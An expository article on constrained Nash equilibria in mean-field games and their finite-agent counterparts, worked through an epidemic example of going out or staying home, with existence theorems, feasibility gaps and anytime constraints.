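# Constrained Nash equilibria in mean-field games and in the finite-agent games they approximate

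## Nash equilibrium in large games and the mean-field model

A mean-field game models strategic behaviour in a very large population of similar agents. Each agent responds to the distribution of the population, such as the fraction of people who are ill or the number of cars on each road, rather than to the actions of particular agents. Economists, engineers and mathematicians use these games to study traffic, crowds, financial markets and epidemics. The game they are interested in usually has a finite number N of agents, but it is too large to solve, so they use the mean-field game instead.

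In an example from *Mean-Field Games with Constraints* (Hu and Lyu, 2025), N people live through an epidemic. Each day, a person is either susceptible or infected and decides whether to go out or stay at home. A person loses 1 point for each day infected and half a point for each day at home. A susceptible person who stays at home cannot catch the disease, while one who goes out catches it with probability 0.9 times the fraction of the population that is both infected and out. An infected person who stays at home recovers by the next day with probability 0.5. Going out lowers that chance, more so when many infected people are out. Each person's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. Hu and Lyu also require each person to keep the expected fraction of days spent infected at or below a threshold γ0.

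### Nash equilibrium

Leave the threshold aside for the moment. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability πₜ(a | s) of each action a in each state s at each time t. Write V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) for the expected total reward of agent i when agent 1 follows π⁽¹⁾, agent 2 follows π⁽²⁾, and so on. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. They form an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε in this way:

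V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ⁱ⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) ≥ V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) − ε, for every agent i and every policy π,

where π on the right takes the place of π⁽ⁱ⁾. An exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0.

The number ε is in units of reward, so in the epidemic an ε of 0.5 means that nobody can gain more by deviating than the reward lost by staying home for one day. Because the definition bounds only this gain, an ε-Nash equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium need not be unique or good for the group. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the example of two people who each pick an apple or a banana and score a point only if they match, so both picking apples is an equilibrium and so is both picking bananas. Guo and Laurière also prove that at least one Nash equilibrium exists in any game with finitely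 many agents, states, actions and time steps, provided that every agent can see the states of all the others.

### One agent's decision problem

If the rest of the world is fixed regardless of what an agent does, the agent faces a Markov decision process (MDP). The sets of states and actions are finite, and so is the horizon T, so the agent acts at times 0, 1, …, T. The initial state has distribution μ0. At time t the agent, in state s, takes an action a, collects a reward rₜ(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability pₜ(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

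An MDP without constraints yields to working backwards. At the last time, the agent picks the action with the highest reward in each state, and this determines what each state is worth at time T. At time T − 1 the agent can then pick the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected worth of the next state, and so on back to the start. In symbols, with the sum running over the possible next states s′,

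V*ₜ(s) = maxₐ [ rₜ(s, a) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a) V*ₜ₊₁(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation. Choosing any one of the best actions at each step is optimal, so there is always an optimal policy that never randomises.

### Why the game with N agents is too big

In an epidemic, other people's states change at random and partly in response to what the agent does. To respond exactly, the agent would have to make its action depend on the states of all N agents. With two states per agent, there are 2ᴺ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred agents. Because the agents are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many are in each state, which reduces the two-state epidemic to 101 cases. But with ten states per agent, a hundred agents can still be divided among the states in about four trillion ways. An equilibrium also requires N policies that are all best replies to one another, so solving one agent's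 problem once is not enough.

Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, identify this curse of dimensionality and agents' limited information as the two obstacles. They note that when agents see only their own state and the distribution of the population, no general theory establishes whether a Nash equilibrium exists. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, started from a similar problem, that the standard approach requires each agent to know every other agent's state and individual characteristics.

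### From a random population to a deterministic flow

In the epidemic it makes no difference which people are infected and out, only how many. In games of this kind, all influence between agents passes through the empirical distribution,

L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ(s, a) = (number of agents in state s taking action a at time t) / N,

and the rewards and transition probabilities take it as an extra argument: rₜ(s, a, L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ) and pₜ(s′ | s, a, L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ).

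The empirical distribution is random, but it varies less as N grows. If each of N people independently goes out with probability 1/2, the fraction who go out has a standard deviation of 0.05 when N is 100 and 0.005 when N is 10,000. The direct effect of one person's choice on that fraction is smaller still, at 1/N. People in an epidemic are not independent, since they infect one another, so this calculation is only a guide. Mathematicians handle this dependence with results on propagation of chaos, which show that agents who interact only through the empirical distribution become nearly independent as N grows. As Guo and Laurière explain, such results often imply that the empirical distribution converges to a deterministic limit.

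The mean-field model starts from that limit and replaces the random L⁽ᴺ⁾ with a mean-field flow L, a deterministic sequence with one distribution Lₜ over states and actions for each time. Given L, a single agent faces an ordinary MDP with rewards rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) and transition probabilities pₜ(s′ | s, a, Lₜ). V(π, L) denotes the agent's expected total reward under policy π. The policy need depend only on the time and the agent's own state, because an agent who knows L in advance would learn nothing by watching the population.

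The flow must in turn come from the agents' own conduct. If all of them follow π, the population starts at Ψ0(π)(s, a) = μ0(s) π0(a | s) and then evolves by

Ψₜ₊₁(π)(s′, a′) = πₜ₊₁(a′ | s′) Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a, Ψₜ(π)) Ψₜ(π)(s, a),

with the sum over all states s and actions a. So Ψ(π) is the flow that π generates. A policy π and a flow L form a mean-field equilibrium when they meet two conditions:

1. Best response: V(π, L) ≥ V(π′, L) for every policy π′.
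2. Consistency: L = Ψ(π).

In the first condition, the agent takes L as given, even though under the second condition L results from all agents' policies. This is valid in the limit because a single agent's policy does not affect L when the population is infinite.

Hu and Lyu work through a very small case in which everyone is infected on the first day and chooses once whether to go out. Let ℓ be the fraction of the population that goes out and α the probability that one particular person does. That person's expected reward over the two days, leaving out any cost of staying at home on the second, is

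−2 + 0.5 (1 − 0.9ℓ) α.

The bracket is positive for every ℓ between 0 and 1, so the best response is always α = 1, and consistency then gives ℓ = 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone goes out, each person is still infected on the second day with probability 0.95, and each earns −1.95. If everyone instead went out with probability 5/9, each would earn about −1.86, the most that any common policy can achieve. This policy is consistent, since it generates ℓ = 5/9, but it is not a best response, because a person who goes out for certain against that population earns −1.75.

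### Origins

Models with agents too small to affect the others individually predate mean-field games. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, used the mathematics that economists had developed for markets with a continuum of traders to show that, under a restriction on the payoffs, a game with a continuum of players has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Schmeidler's games are static, meaning that everyone acts only once. Guo and Laurière mention 1988 work by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal among the early dynamic versions.

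Two groups then developed the modern theory independently in the mid-2000s. Huang and colleagues, working from control engineering, split the game into an optimal control problem, in which the agent treats the population's distribution as an outside signal, and a requirement that the resulting behaviour reproduce that distribution. They called this principle Nash certainty equivalence. Lasry and Lions (2007) gave the theory its current name in *Mean field games*, where they drew an analogy with statistical physics and took their examples from economics and finance. Both groups worked in continuous time, where an equilibrium solves a system of differential equations. The discrete model above keeps the same two conditions but needs only finite sums.

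### Adding a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process restores the limit on personal risk. The agent receives a reward and also incurs a cost cₜ(s, a, Lₜ). It maximises V(π, L) only over policies whose expected total cost C(π, L) is at most γ0. With several kinds of cost, γ0 has one entry for each. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a person whose policy satisfies it can still be ill every day through bad luck.

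Under such a limit, the best policy may have to be randomised. An example is the two-day epidemic with the fraction going out fixed at ℓ = 0.4 and the cost defined as the probability of infection on the second day. Staying at home for certain gives an infection probability of 0.5 and a reward of −2, while going out for certain gives 0.68 and −1.68. If the limit γ0 is 0.59, going out for certain breaks it, and staying at home leaves part of the allowance unused. Going out with probability 1/2 brings the risk to exactly 0.59 and earns −1.84, which is the best the person can do. Having half the people always go out and the other half always stay at home would not satisfy the limit, because it applies to each agent separately and those who always go out would exceed it.

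Loosening the threshold in this example by 0.01 would raise the best reward by about 0.018. The ratio, roughly 1.78, is the multiplier of the constraint. If a penalty of that size per unit of infection risk replaced the threshold, going out, staying at home and every mixture of the two would be equally attractive. The penalty therefore makes the person willing to randomise, but the threshold is still needed to determine how often they go out.

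The general reason comes from the occupation measure d, where dₜ(s, a) is the probability that one agent is in state s and takes action a at time t. The expected total reward is the sum of dₜ(s, a) rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) over times, states and actions, and the expected total cost has the same form, so for a fixed flow both are linear in d. The possible occupation measures form a set with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies without randomness. A linear function on such a set always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP never requires a random choice. A cost limit cuts off part of the set and creates new corners along the cut. The best of these may lie between two of the old corners, in which case the optimal policy has to randomize. Dividing dₜ(s, a) by the total probability of being in state s at time t turns an occupation measure back into a policy. Where that probability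 is zero, the policy can choose any action.

Working backwards in the usual way also fails. The limit applies to the whole run, averaged over all possible outcomes, so whether an agent can go out on the third day and stay within the limit depends on the risks it would have run in situations that never arose. Hu and Lyu say they could not reuse the usual existence proof because this setting has no Bellman equations.

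The notation for the two games runs in parallel, with C⁽ⁱ⁾ for the expected total cost of agent i in the finite game:

| | Game with N agents | Mean-field model |
|---|---|---|
| Population at time t | L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ, random | Lₜ, deterministic |
| An agent's expected total reward | V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) | V(π, L) |
| An agent's expected total cost | C⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) | C(π, L) |
| Upper limit on that cost | γ0 | γ0 |
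| Direct effect of one agent on the population | 1/N | none |

Guo and Laurière describe two ways to connect finite games and mean-field games. One is to follow the equilibria of larger and larger finite games and check whether they approach a mean-field equilibrium. The other is to solve the mean-field game, give its equilibrium policy to all N agents, and determine how much any one agent could gain by deviating. The second is more useful for solving a finite game, since it does not require finding an exact equilibrium of that game. It is well supported for games without constraints. Saldi and colleagues, for instance, proved that under mild assumptions the mean-field policy is approximately an equilibrium once N is large enough, provided that agents can deviate only to policies that depend on time and their own state.

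A cost limit makes it harder to carry an equilibrium over from the limiting game to the finite one. Agents in the finite game face L⁽ᴺ⁾ rather than L, so a policy whose cost under L is exactly γ0, like the randomised one above, may exceed γ0 among N agents. The set of deviations available to each agent can also change. When does the limiting game's equilibrium remain approximately valid for N agents with cost limits, and how large is the error?

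## Defining equilibrium when finitely many agents face constraints

Whether a mean-field policy is nearly an equilibrium among N agents depends on how that equilibrium is defined. In the finite game of Hu and Lyu, agent i chooses a policy π⁽ⁱ⁾ that depends only on time and the agent's own state. The agent seeks a high expected reward V⁽ⁱ⁾ and must keep its expected cost C⁽ⁱ⁾ at or below γ0. Both quantities depend on all N policies through the empirical distribution.

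In a deviation, one agent switches to a different policy for the whole game while the other N − 1 agents keep theirs. The others may still behave differently, because their actions depend on their states and the deviator may have infected them. Hu and Lyu point out that, because of this feedback, the deviator does not face an ordinary MDP even when everyone else's policy is fixed.

The two-day epidemic is small enough to solve with just two people. Both start infected, and they go out on the first day with probabilities α₁ and α₂. The fraction of the population that is out now includes the person deciding, so someone who goes out faces a fraction of 1 if the other person is out too and 1/2 if not. Person 1's risk of still being infected on the second day is

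C⁽¹⁾ = 0.5 + 0.225 α₁ (1 + α₂),

and person 1's expected reward, again leaving out any cost of staying at home on the second day, is

V⁽¹⁾ = −2 + α₁ (0.275 − 0.225 α₂).

Person 2's formulas are the same with α₁ and α₂ exchanged. The bracket in the reward is always positive, so without a limit both would go out for certain.

### Whose conduct affects the limit

Four kinds of limit could hold person 1 back:

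| Kind of limit | Example | Policies open to person 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of actions | Nobody may go out | α₁ = 0 |
| Own cost, own conduct only | Go out with probability at most 1/2 | α₁ ≤ 1/2 |
| Own cost that depends on others | Own infection risk at most 0.6 | α₁ ≤ 4 / (9(1 + α₂)) |
| One limit shared by all | Average of the two risks at most 0.6 | α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁α₂ ≤ 8/9 |

A constraint that restricts an agent to a fixed set of actions, or limits a cost that depends only on the agent's own behavior, just makes the set of policies smaller. Person 1's options are then the same whatever person 2 does, and the usual definition of Nash equilibrium applies without change. But a limit on person 1's infection risk makes those options depend on person 2's behavior. Person 1 can choose α₁ as high as 4/9 if person 2 stays at home, but only as high as 2/9 if person 2 is certain to go out.

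A cost can depend on other people even when they do not appear in its formula. Suppose each person in a longer epidemic may go out on at most half the days, in expectation. Someone who goes out only when healthy will go out less when infection is common, so whether this policy meets the limit depends on everyone else. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, distinguish two ways of writing such a limit. A subscription constraint applies to the probabilities that a policy prescribes in each state, as when a customer pays in advance for the planned use of a service. A realisation-based constraint applies to the expected cost of what happens, which also depends on how often each state occurs. The thresholds in Hu and Lyu's game are realisation-based.

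### The constrained Nash equilibrium

Fix the policies of everyone but agent i. The feasible set F⁽ⁱ⁾ contains every policy π that keeps agent i within its own limit:

C⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) ≤ γ0,

where π takes the place of π⁽ⁱ⁾. The policies π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾ form a constrained Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i,

1. π⁽ⁱ⁾ belongs to F⁽ⁱ⁾, and
2. V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ⁱ⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) ≥ V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) for every π in F⁽ⁱ⁾.

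If each of the two people must keep their own infection risk at or below 0.6, each goes out as often as the limit permits. That gives α₁(1 + α₂) = 4/9 and α₂(1 + α₁) = 4/9, and the only solution is α₁ = α₂ = 1/3. Each then has a risk of exactly 0.6 and a reward of about −1.933. Each would get −1.95 if both went out for certain, so the limit makes both slightly better off in this case.

The definition comes from economics. Debreu (1952), in *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, considered social systems in which the actions of all the other agents determine the subset of actions from which an agent may choose. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem*, illustrate this with a supermarket shopper who must stay within a budget. What the shopper can afford depends on what an employer pays and on prices, which depend on other people's supply and demand.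 In Debreu's social equilibrium, each agent plays a feasible strategy and none can gain by switching to another feasible one. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used a generalised game of this kind, which they called an abstract economy, to simplify their proof that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists in games where every player's strategy may affect every other player's payoff and constraints, and found conditions under which it is unique. Games in which all players share a single constraint are now named after Rosen. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* reduces such games to classical ones and derives Rosen's existence result from Arrow and Debreu's.

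### What a deviator owes the others

The feasible set F⁽ⁱ⁾ refers only to agent i's cost. A deviation that pushes another agent over its limit is therefore still allowed.

Suppose person 1 goes out with probability 0.2 and person 2 with probability 0.37, which puts person 2's risk at the limit of 0.6. Person 1's own risk is below the limit, so person 1 can gain by raising α₁ to about 0.32, though this raises person 2's risk to 0.61. The definition permits this move, so the original pair of policies is not an equilibrium. If person 1 also had to keep person 2 within the limit, neither could go out more often, and the same pair would be an equilibrium.

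*Constrained Games* (2009) argues that the modeller must specify not only each player's own payoff and constraints but also how much a player values others meeting theirs. The paper compares three attitudes and finds completely different equilibrium behaviour under each. Hu and Lyu's definition assumes players are indifferent to whether others meet their constraints, which is reasonable where each person answers for their own exposure. It fits less well where an agent that broke its limit would have to leave the game, since a rival might then deviate in order to force it out.

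This choice does not arise under a shared constraint, because every agent has the same limit, and an agent that keeps within its own also keeps everyone else within theirs. If the two people must keep the average of their risks at or below 0.6, a person who deviates must also keep the average within that limit. The policies α₁ = α₂ = 1/3 are still an equilibrium, but so are α₁ = 8/9 and α₂ = 0, because person 1 uses the whole allowance, so person 2 cannot go out at all.

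Shared constraints also allow a simpler proof of existence. Das and Eksin (2024), in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, study games with a potential, a single function Φ of all the policies. When one agent changes policy, the change in Φ differs from the change in that agent's value by at most α. (This α is a measure of error, not a probability of going out.) If the agents' policies maximise Φ subject to the shared constraints, a permitted deviation still satisfies those constraints and so cannot raise Φ. The deviator therefore gains at most α. The proof requires only that Φ be continuous and that some policies satisfy the constraints. Every Markov game has such a potential for some α, but the guarantee is weak if α is large.

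This proof does not carry over to individual constraints, because one agent's permitted deviation can break another agent's limit, as in the example with probabilities 0.2 and 0.37. Such a deviation leads outside the set over which Φ was maximised.

### Why existence requires slack

With individual constraints, the standard proof that an equilibrium exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some set of policies are all best replies to one another. The theorem applies when the best replies to any given policies form a non-empty convex set and when the limit of a sequence of best replies is itself a best reply. The second condition can fail if the feasible set changes abruptly.

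For example, suppose that Ann gains a point by going out but must have no chance of meeting Bob. Bob loses half a point by going out and gains a point if he meets Ann. Let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob go out, so they meet with probability ab. This game has no equilibrium, even with randomised policies. If b is above zero, Ann must stay at home, and then Bob prefers to stay at home too. If b is zero, Ann goes out for certain, and then Bob prefers to go out.

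Now let Ann accept a small probability δ < 1/2 of meeting Bob. She can go out with probability a whenever ab ≤ δ. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, with a = 1/2 and b = 2δ. Ann is at her limit, and Bob is indifferent between going out and staying at home. As δ shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach a = 1/2 and b = 0. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because if Bob never goes out, Ann can go out with certainty.

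The problem arises because, with δ = 0, Ann can go out only when b is exactly zero. Debreu's theorem excludes such cases by assuming lower hemicontinuity, as Dasgupta and Maskin explain. This condition requires that if a strategy is feasible against certain policies of the others, some nearby strategy is feasible against any policies close to those. The opposite kind of jump, in which strategies are feasible up to a limit but not at it, cannot occur when costs are continuous and the constraint has the form C ≤ γ0.

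Slack ensures lower hemicontinuity because it guarantees the agent a policy with a cost of at most γ0 − δ, which can be mixed into a feasible policy whose cost is exactly γ0. Without slack, no such policy exists. In a Markov game, cost is linear in the agent's occupation measure when the others' policies are fixed, so shifting a small weight λ from the original policy's occupation measure to that of the lower-cost policy gives a mixture that costs at most γ0 − λδ. This mixture is close to the original policy and remains feasible if the others change their policies slightly.

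### Existence theorems for constrained Markov games

Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz brought these ideas to Markov games in 2000. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, credit them with the first study of constrained games with finitely many states and actions. In their model, the players jointly control one Markov chain, and everyone sees its state and all past actions. Altman and Shwartz proved that if each player has enough slack in its constraints, an equilibrium exists in stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every time step. Their result covers discounted costs, where later costs count for less, and long-run average costs under a further condition on the chain.

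One approach uses linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints. Once the other players' stationary policies are fixed, a player can find a best reply by choosing an occupation measure that optimises its expected payoff, subject to its cost limits and the equations for how the state evolves. The others' policies determine the coefficients of this program, so the players' programs are coupled. A stationary equilibrium is a simultaneous solution to all of them.

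Occupation measures are needed here because averaging two feasible policies state by state can produce an infeasible one. Averaging their occupation measures averages their costs, so the result stays within the limits. In games without constraints, the usual proof can use policies directly, since any mixture of optimal actions in each state is also optimal.

Singh and Hemachandra combined the coupled linear programs into a single optimisation problem for two special classes of game. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose value bounds that of the first, and the two values are equal only at an optimum. The sum of the gaps between these values over all players is never negative and is zero exactly at the stationary equilibria. But the combined problem is generally not convex, so a general-purpose solver may get stuck before the sum reaches zero.

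Full information is a strong assumption when there are many agents. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2007) drops it, but lets players affect one another only through their costs, including the costs subject to limits. Each player controls a separate Markov chain, whose transitions don't depend on the other players, and sees only its own states and actions. A player may not base its actions on the costs it has incurred, because these would reveal information about what the others are doing. The paper's examples come from power control in wireless networks.

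Altman and colleagues prove that a stationary equilibrium exists under two conditions. First, each player's chain must settle into a single long-run pattern under any stationary policy that player uses. Second, each player must have one policy that keeps all its constrained costs below their limits by at least a fixed margin η > 0, whatever the others do. They call this second condition a strong Slater condition, after the slack condition in optimisation theory, and warn that without it the continuity needed for the proof can fail even with a single player. The two-person epidemic with a limit of 0.6 satisfies this condition because staying at home keeps a person's risk at 0.5, whatever the other person does.

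Jaśkiewicz and Nowak return to full information and discounted costs but allow a countably infinite set of states. Their slack condition is weaker, since the policy that meets the limits strictly may depend on what the other players are doing. The main difficulty with infinitely many states is that probability can drift towards ever more distant ones, so the space used in the standard fixed-point proof is no longer compact. Earlier authors approximated such games by games with finitely many states. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak instead start from the compact, convex set of occupation measures that the players could produce if they acted as one decision-maker, and derive a suitable space for each player from it. They also found an error in an earlier proof for games with bounded costs and proved the result themselves.

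None of these theorems covers the epidemic with N people whose policies depend only on their own health. These people lack the information that Altman and Shwartz's players have, and their health depends on what others do, which the 2007 theorem excludes. The mean-field approach does not need such a theorem because it supplies a particular policy to test, and that policy only has to be approximately an equilibrium.

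### Two tolerances

In a game without constraints, one number ε is enough to say how close a set of policies is to equilibrium. With constraints there are two ways to fall short: an agent may be able to gain by switching, and it may be over its limit. Hu and Lyu measure the second with the feasibility gap,

G⁽ⁱ⁾ = ‖ max(0, C⁽ⁱ⁾ − γ0) ‖.

With one kind of cost, agent i's gap is the amount by which its cost exceeds its threshold, or zero if it does not. With several, the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared excesses. An agent that exceeds one threshold by 0.03 and another by 0.04 has a gap of 0.05, and being well under a third threshold does not reduce it.

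A set of policies is an (ε1, ε2)-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i,

- V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) ≤ V⁽ⁱ⁾(π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ⁱ⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾) + ε1 for every π in F⁽ⁱ⁾, and
- G⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ ε2.

When both tolerances are zero, this is the constrained Nash equilibrium defined earlier.

ε1 and ε2 have to be considered together. Suppose both people in the two-day epidemic go out for certain, even though each has a risk limit of 0.6. Each earns −1.95. A person who switched to a feasible policy could go out with probability at most 2/9 and would earn about −1.99. Nobody can gain from a permitted deviation, so ε1 can be zero, but both people have a risk of 0.95, so ε2 has to be at least 0.35. A policy that breaks the limit can therefore look stable, because it is compared only with policies that satisfy the limit. If both people stay at home instead, ε2 can be zero, but each could gain about 0.12 by going out with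 probability 4/9.

Separate values of ε for the two conditions are useful because the quantities have different units. In the epidemic, ε1 is in points of reward and ε2 is a probability of infection, and someone may care a great deal about one and little about the other. Requiring ε2 = 0 would be too strict for many purposes. If the two people went out with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3, their risk would be 0.6025, and the policy would fail for exceeding the limit by a quarter of a percentage point.

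Whether the limits must hold exactly also affects whether an equilibrium can be proved to exist. In *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) study games with very general state spaces, where an exact stationary equilibrium need not exist. They distinguish an approximate equilibrium, in which costs may exceed their limits by ε, from an ε-equilibrium, in which they may not. In both, no player can gain more than ε from a deviation that meets the limits exactly. They prove that stationary approximate equilibria exist for every ε > 0 and remark that this does not require slack. Their method builds policies that are constant over large blocks of states, and the costs of these policies may slightly exceed the limits. They left open whether ε-equilibria exist in these games.

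Hu and Lyu's definition still needs slack, even though it allows a small excess. If agent i has no feasible policy, F⁽ⁱ⁾ is empty and there is nothing to compare the agent's reward with. They therefore assume that, for any mean-field flow, a single policy meets all the thresholds with a margin δ, which ensures that F⁽ⁱ⁾ is not empty once N is large enough.

### Limits that hold at every moment

All these definitions restrict only the expected cost. An anytime constraint is stricter and requires that, with probability 1, the accumulated cost never exceed a budget B.

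Suppose people may make at most three outings in ten days. A person who goes out each day with probability 0.3 makes three outings on average, which meets a limit of three on the expected number, but goes out more than three times in about 35% of runs. Going out on the first three days and then staying at home would satisfy the anytime version of the limit. But someone who wants to go out only when healthy, and to use all three outings if possible, has to keep count, because the day and their current health don't determine how many outings they have made.

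McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this kind of limit for a single agent. They showed that the agent needs both the current state and its accumulated cost to choose the best action, and that with both there is always an optimal policy that does not randomise. Under a limit on expected cost, by contrast, the agent can ignore its accumulated cost but may have to randomise.

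*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends the idea to games. In an anytime-constrained equilibrium, every player stays within budget and no player can gain from a feasible deviation. McMahan counts a deviation as feasible only if it keeps all players, not just the deviator, within their budgets. The same is true under a shared constraint, but not in Hu and Lyu's game.

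Existence then does not require slack in the constraints. McMahan proves that, if each cost can take only finitely many values, a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate their random choices, exists exactly when some feasible joint policy does. For a Nash equilibrium, there must be a feasible policy in which players randomise independently. The proof adds the accumulated costs to the state and removes every joint action that could lead to a violation later. The remaining game can be solved by working backwards, which is impossible when the limit applies to expected costs.

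But there may be no feasible policy. In the two-day epidemic, everyone is infected on the first day, and even a person who stays at home has a 50% chance of being infected on the second. An anytime limit of one infected day is therefore impossible to meet, although a limit of 1.6 on the expected number of infected days gives the equilibrium in which both people go out with probability 1/3. McMahan shows that deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard even for two-player games with a single state, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. McMahan's polynomial-time method avoids this obstacle by letting players exceed their budgets slightly, and it works when no single cost is too large relative to the budget.

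## Defining the constrained mean-field equilibrium and checking that one exists

In the finite game, the policies open to an agent depend on what the other N − 1 agents do. In the mean-field game they depend only on the flow L. An agent may choose any policy in the feasible set

F(L) = { π : C(π, L) ≤ γ0 }.

Hu and Lyu, whose paper appeared in October 2025, define a constrained mean-field equilibrium as a policy π and a flow L that meet two conditions:

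1. Best response: π belongs to F(L), and V(π, L) ≥ V(π′, L) for every policy π′ in F(L).
2. Consistency: L = Ψ(π).

This definition differs from the one without limits only in the best-response condition. Since π generates L, the two conditions together require C(π, Ψ(π)) ≤ γ0, so everyone must stay within the limit in the population that their common policy produces. A deviator must also stay within the limit, with L unchanged because one agent in an infinite population cannot change the flow. For the same reason, a deviation cannot push anyone else over a limit, so it no longer matters whether deviators are required to keep others within theirs.

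Hu and Lyu give three examples of constraints for the epidemic. Two limit the expected fraction of days a person spends infected and the expected fraction of days a person goes out. These are individual constraints, which Hu and Lyu call agent-population-level, because the person's policy affects whether they hold. The third limits the average fraction of the population that is infected, which makes it a population-level constraint. Whether it holds depends only on L, so F(L) contains either every policy or none. A population-level constraint can therefore rule out a flow, but it never changes which policy is best against a flow it allows. An individual constraint can change the best policy, so it can create equilibria that the unconstrained game does not have.

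### An epidemic with a single decision

The two-day epidemic, in which everyone starts infected and chooses once, shows the difference. As before, a person who goes out with probability α when a fraction ℓ of the population is out expects a reward of −2 + 0.5(1 − 0.9ℓ)α. The probability that this person is still infected on the second day is

0.5 + 0.45αℓ.

Suppose each person must keep their own probability of infection at or below γ0. The reward rises with α, so the best response is to go out as often as the limit allows. That means α = (γ0 − 0.5)/(0.45ℓ), or α = 1 if this ratio exceeds 1. Consistency requires α = ℓ, which gives

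α = √((γ0 − 0.5)/0.45), capped at 1,

for any γ0 above 0.5. When γ0 is 0.6, each person goes out with probability 0.4714. In the game with only two people the answer was 1/3, because there a person who goes out noticeably adds to the crowd that they meet.

| Limit γ0 | Probability of going out | Expected reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no equilibrium | – | – |
| 0.51 | 0.149 | −1.935 | 6.45 |
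| 0.6 | 0.471 | −1.864 | 1.36 |
| 0.639 | 0.556 | −1.861 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.816 | −1.892 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.950 | 0 |

With the rest of the population fixed, raising α by a small amount adds 0.5(1 − 0.9ℓ) times that amount to the reward and 0.45ℓ times that amount to the risk, so the multiplier is

λ = 0.5(1 − 0.9ℓ)/(0.45ℓ),

or about 1.36 when ℓ = 0.4714. One person with a private limit of 0.61 instead of 0.6 would gain about 0.014. If the limit rose to 0.61 for everyone, more infected people would go out and each person would gain only about 0.0015. Above 0.639, loosening the limit for everyone makes everyone worse off, even though each person would still like a looser limit for themselves.

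Suppose the same limit of 0.6 instead applies to the fraction of the population infected on the second day. No single person can change that fraction, so everyone still prefers to go out for certain, and 95% of people are infected. Hu and Lyu conclude that no equilibrium exists under the population-level constraint unless the limit γ0 is at least 0.95.

With the individual constraint, an equilibrium fails to exist only when the risk limit is 0.5 or lower. Below 0.5 nobody has a feasible policy, since even a person who stays at home has a risk of 0.5. At exactly 0.5 everyone has a feasible policy, but the limit requires αℓ = 0. If nobody else goes out, going out adds no risk, so everyone goes out with certainty. If anybody else goes out, everyone must stay at home. In both cases the resulting behaviour differs from the population behaviour that people were responding to, so there is no equilibrium.

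### The best response as a linear program

To prove existence in general, Hu and Lyu first rewrite the agent's problem in terms of its occupation measure d. For a fixed flow L, the agent chooses d to maximise

Σ rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) dₜ(s, a),

summed over all times, states and actions, subject to four requirements:

- Σ d₀(s, a) = μ0(s) for every state s, summing over actions.
- Σ dₜ₊₁(s′, a′) = Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a, Lₜ) dₜ(s, a) for every next state s′ and every time t before T, with the left side summed over a′ and the right side over s and a.
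- Σ cₜ(s, a, Lₜ) dₜ(s, a) ≤ γ0, summed over all times, states and actions.
- dₜ(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout.

The two equalities ensure that some policy produces d. They require the agent's initial state to have distribution μ0 and the probability of arriving in a state to equal the probability of being there. The program is linear in d because L is fixed. For an epidemic lasting eleven days, with two states and two actions, it has only 44 variables, 22 equations and one cost limit, so a standard solver can solve it immediately.

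The linear program also bounds how much an agent must randomise to meet its limits. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomise in more than K states. For a finite horizon, counting the non-zero entries at a corner of the feasible set shows that the agent needs to randomise in at most K combinations of time and state. An equilibrium may need more randomisation, because the agents' choices must also reproduce L. For example, drivers choosing between two identical roads that slow down with traffic must split evenly in equilibrium, even without any limit on cost.

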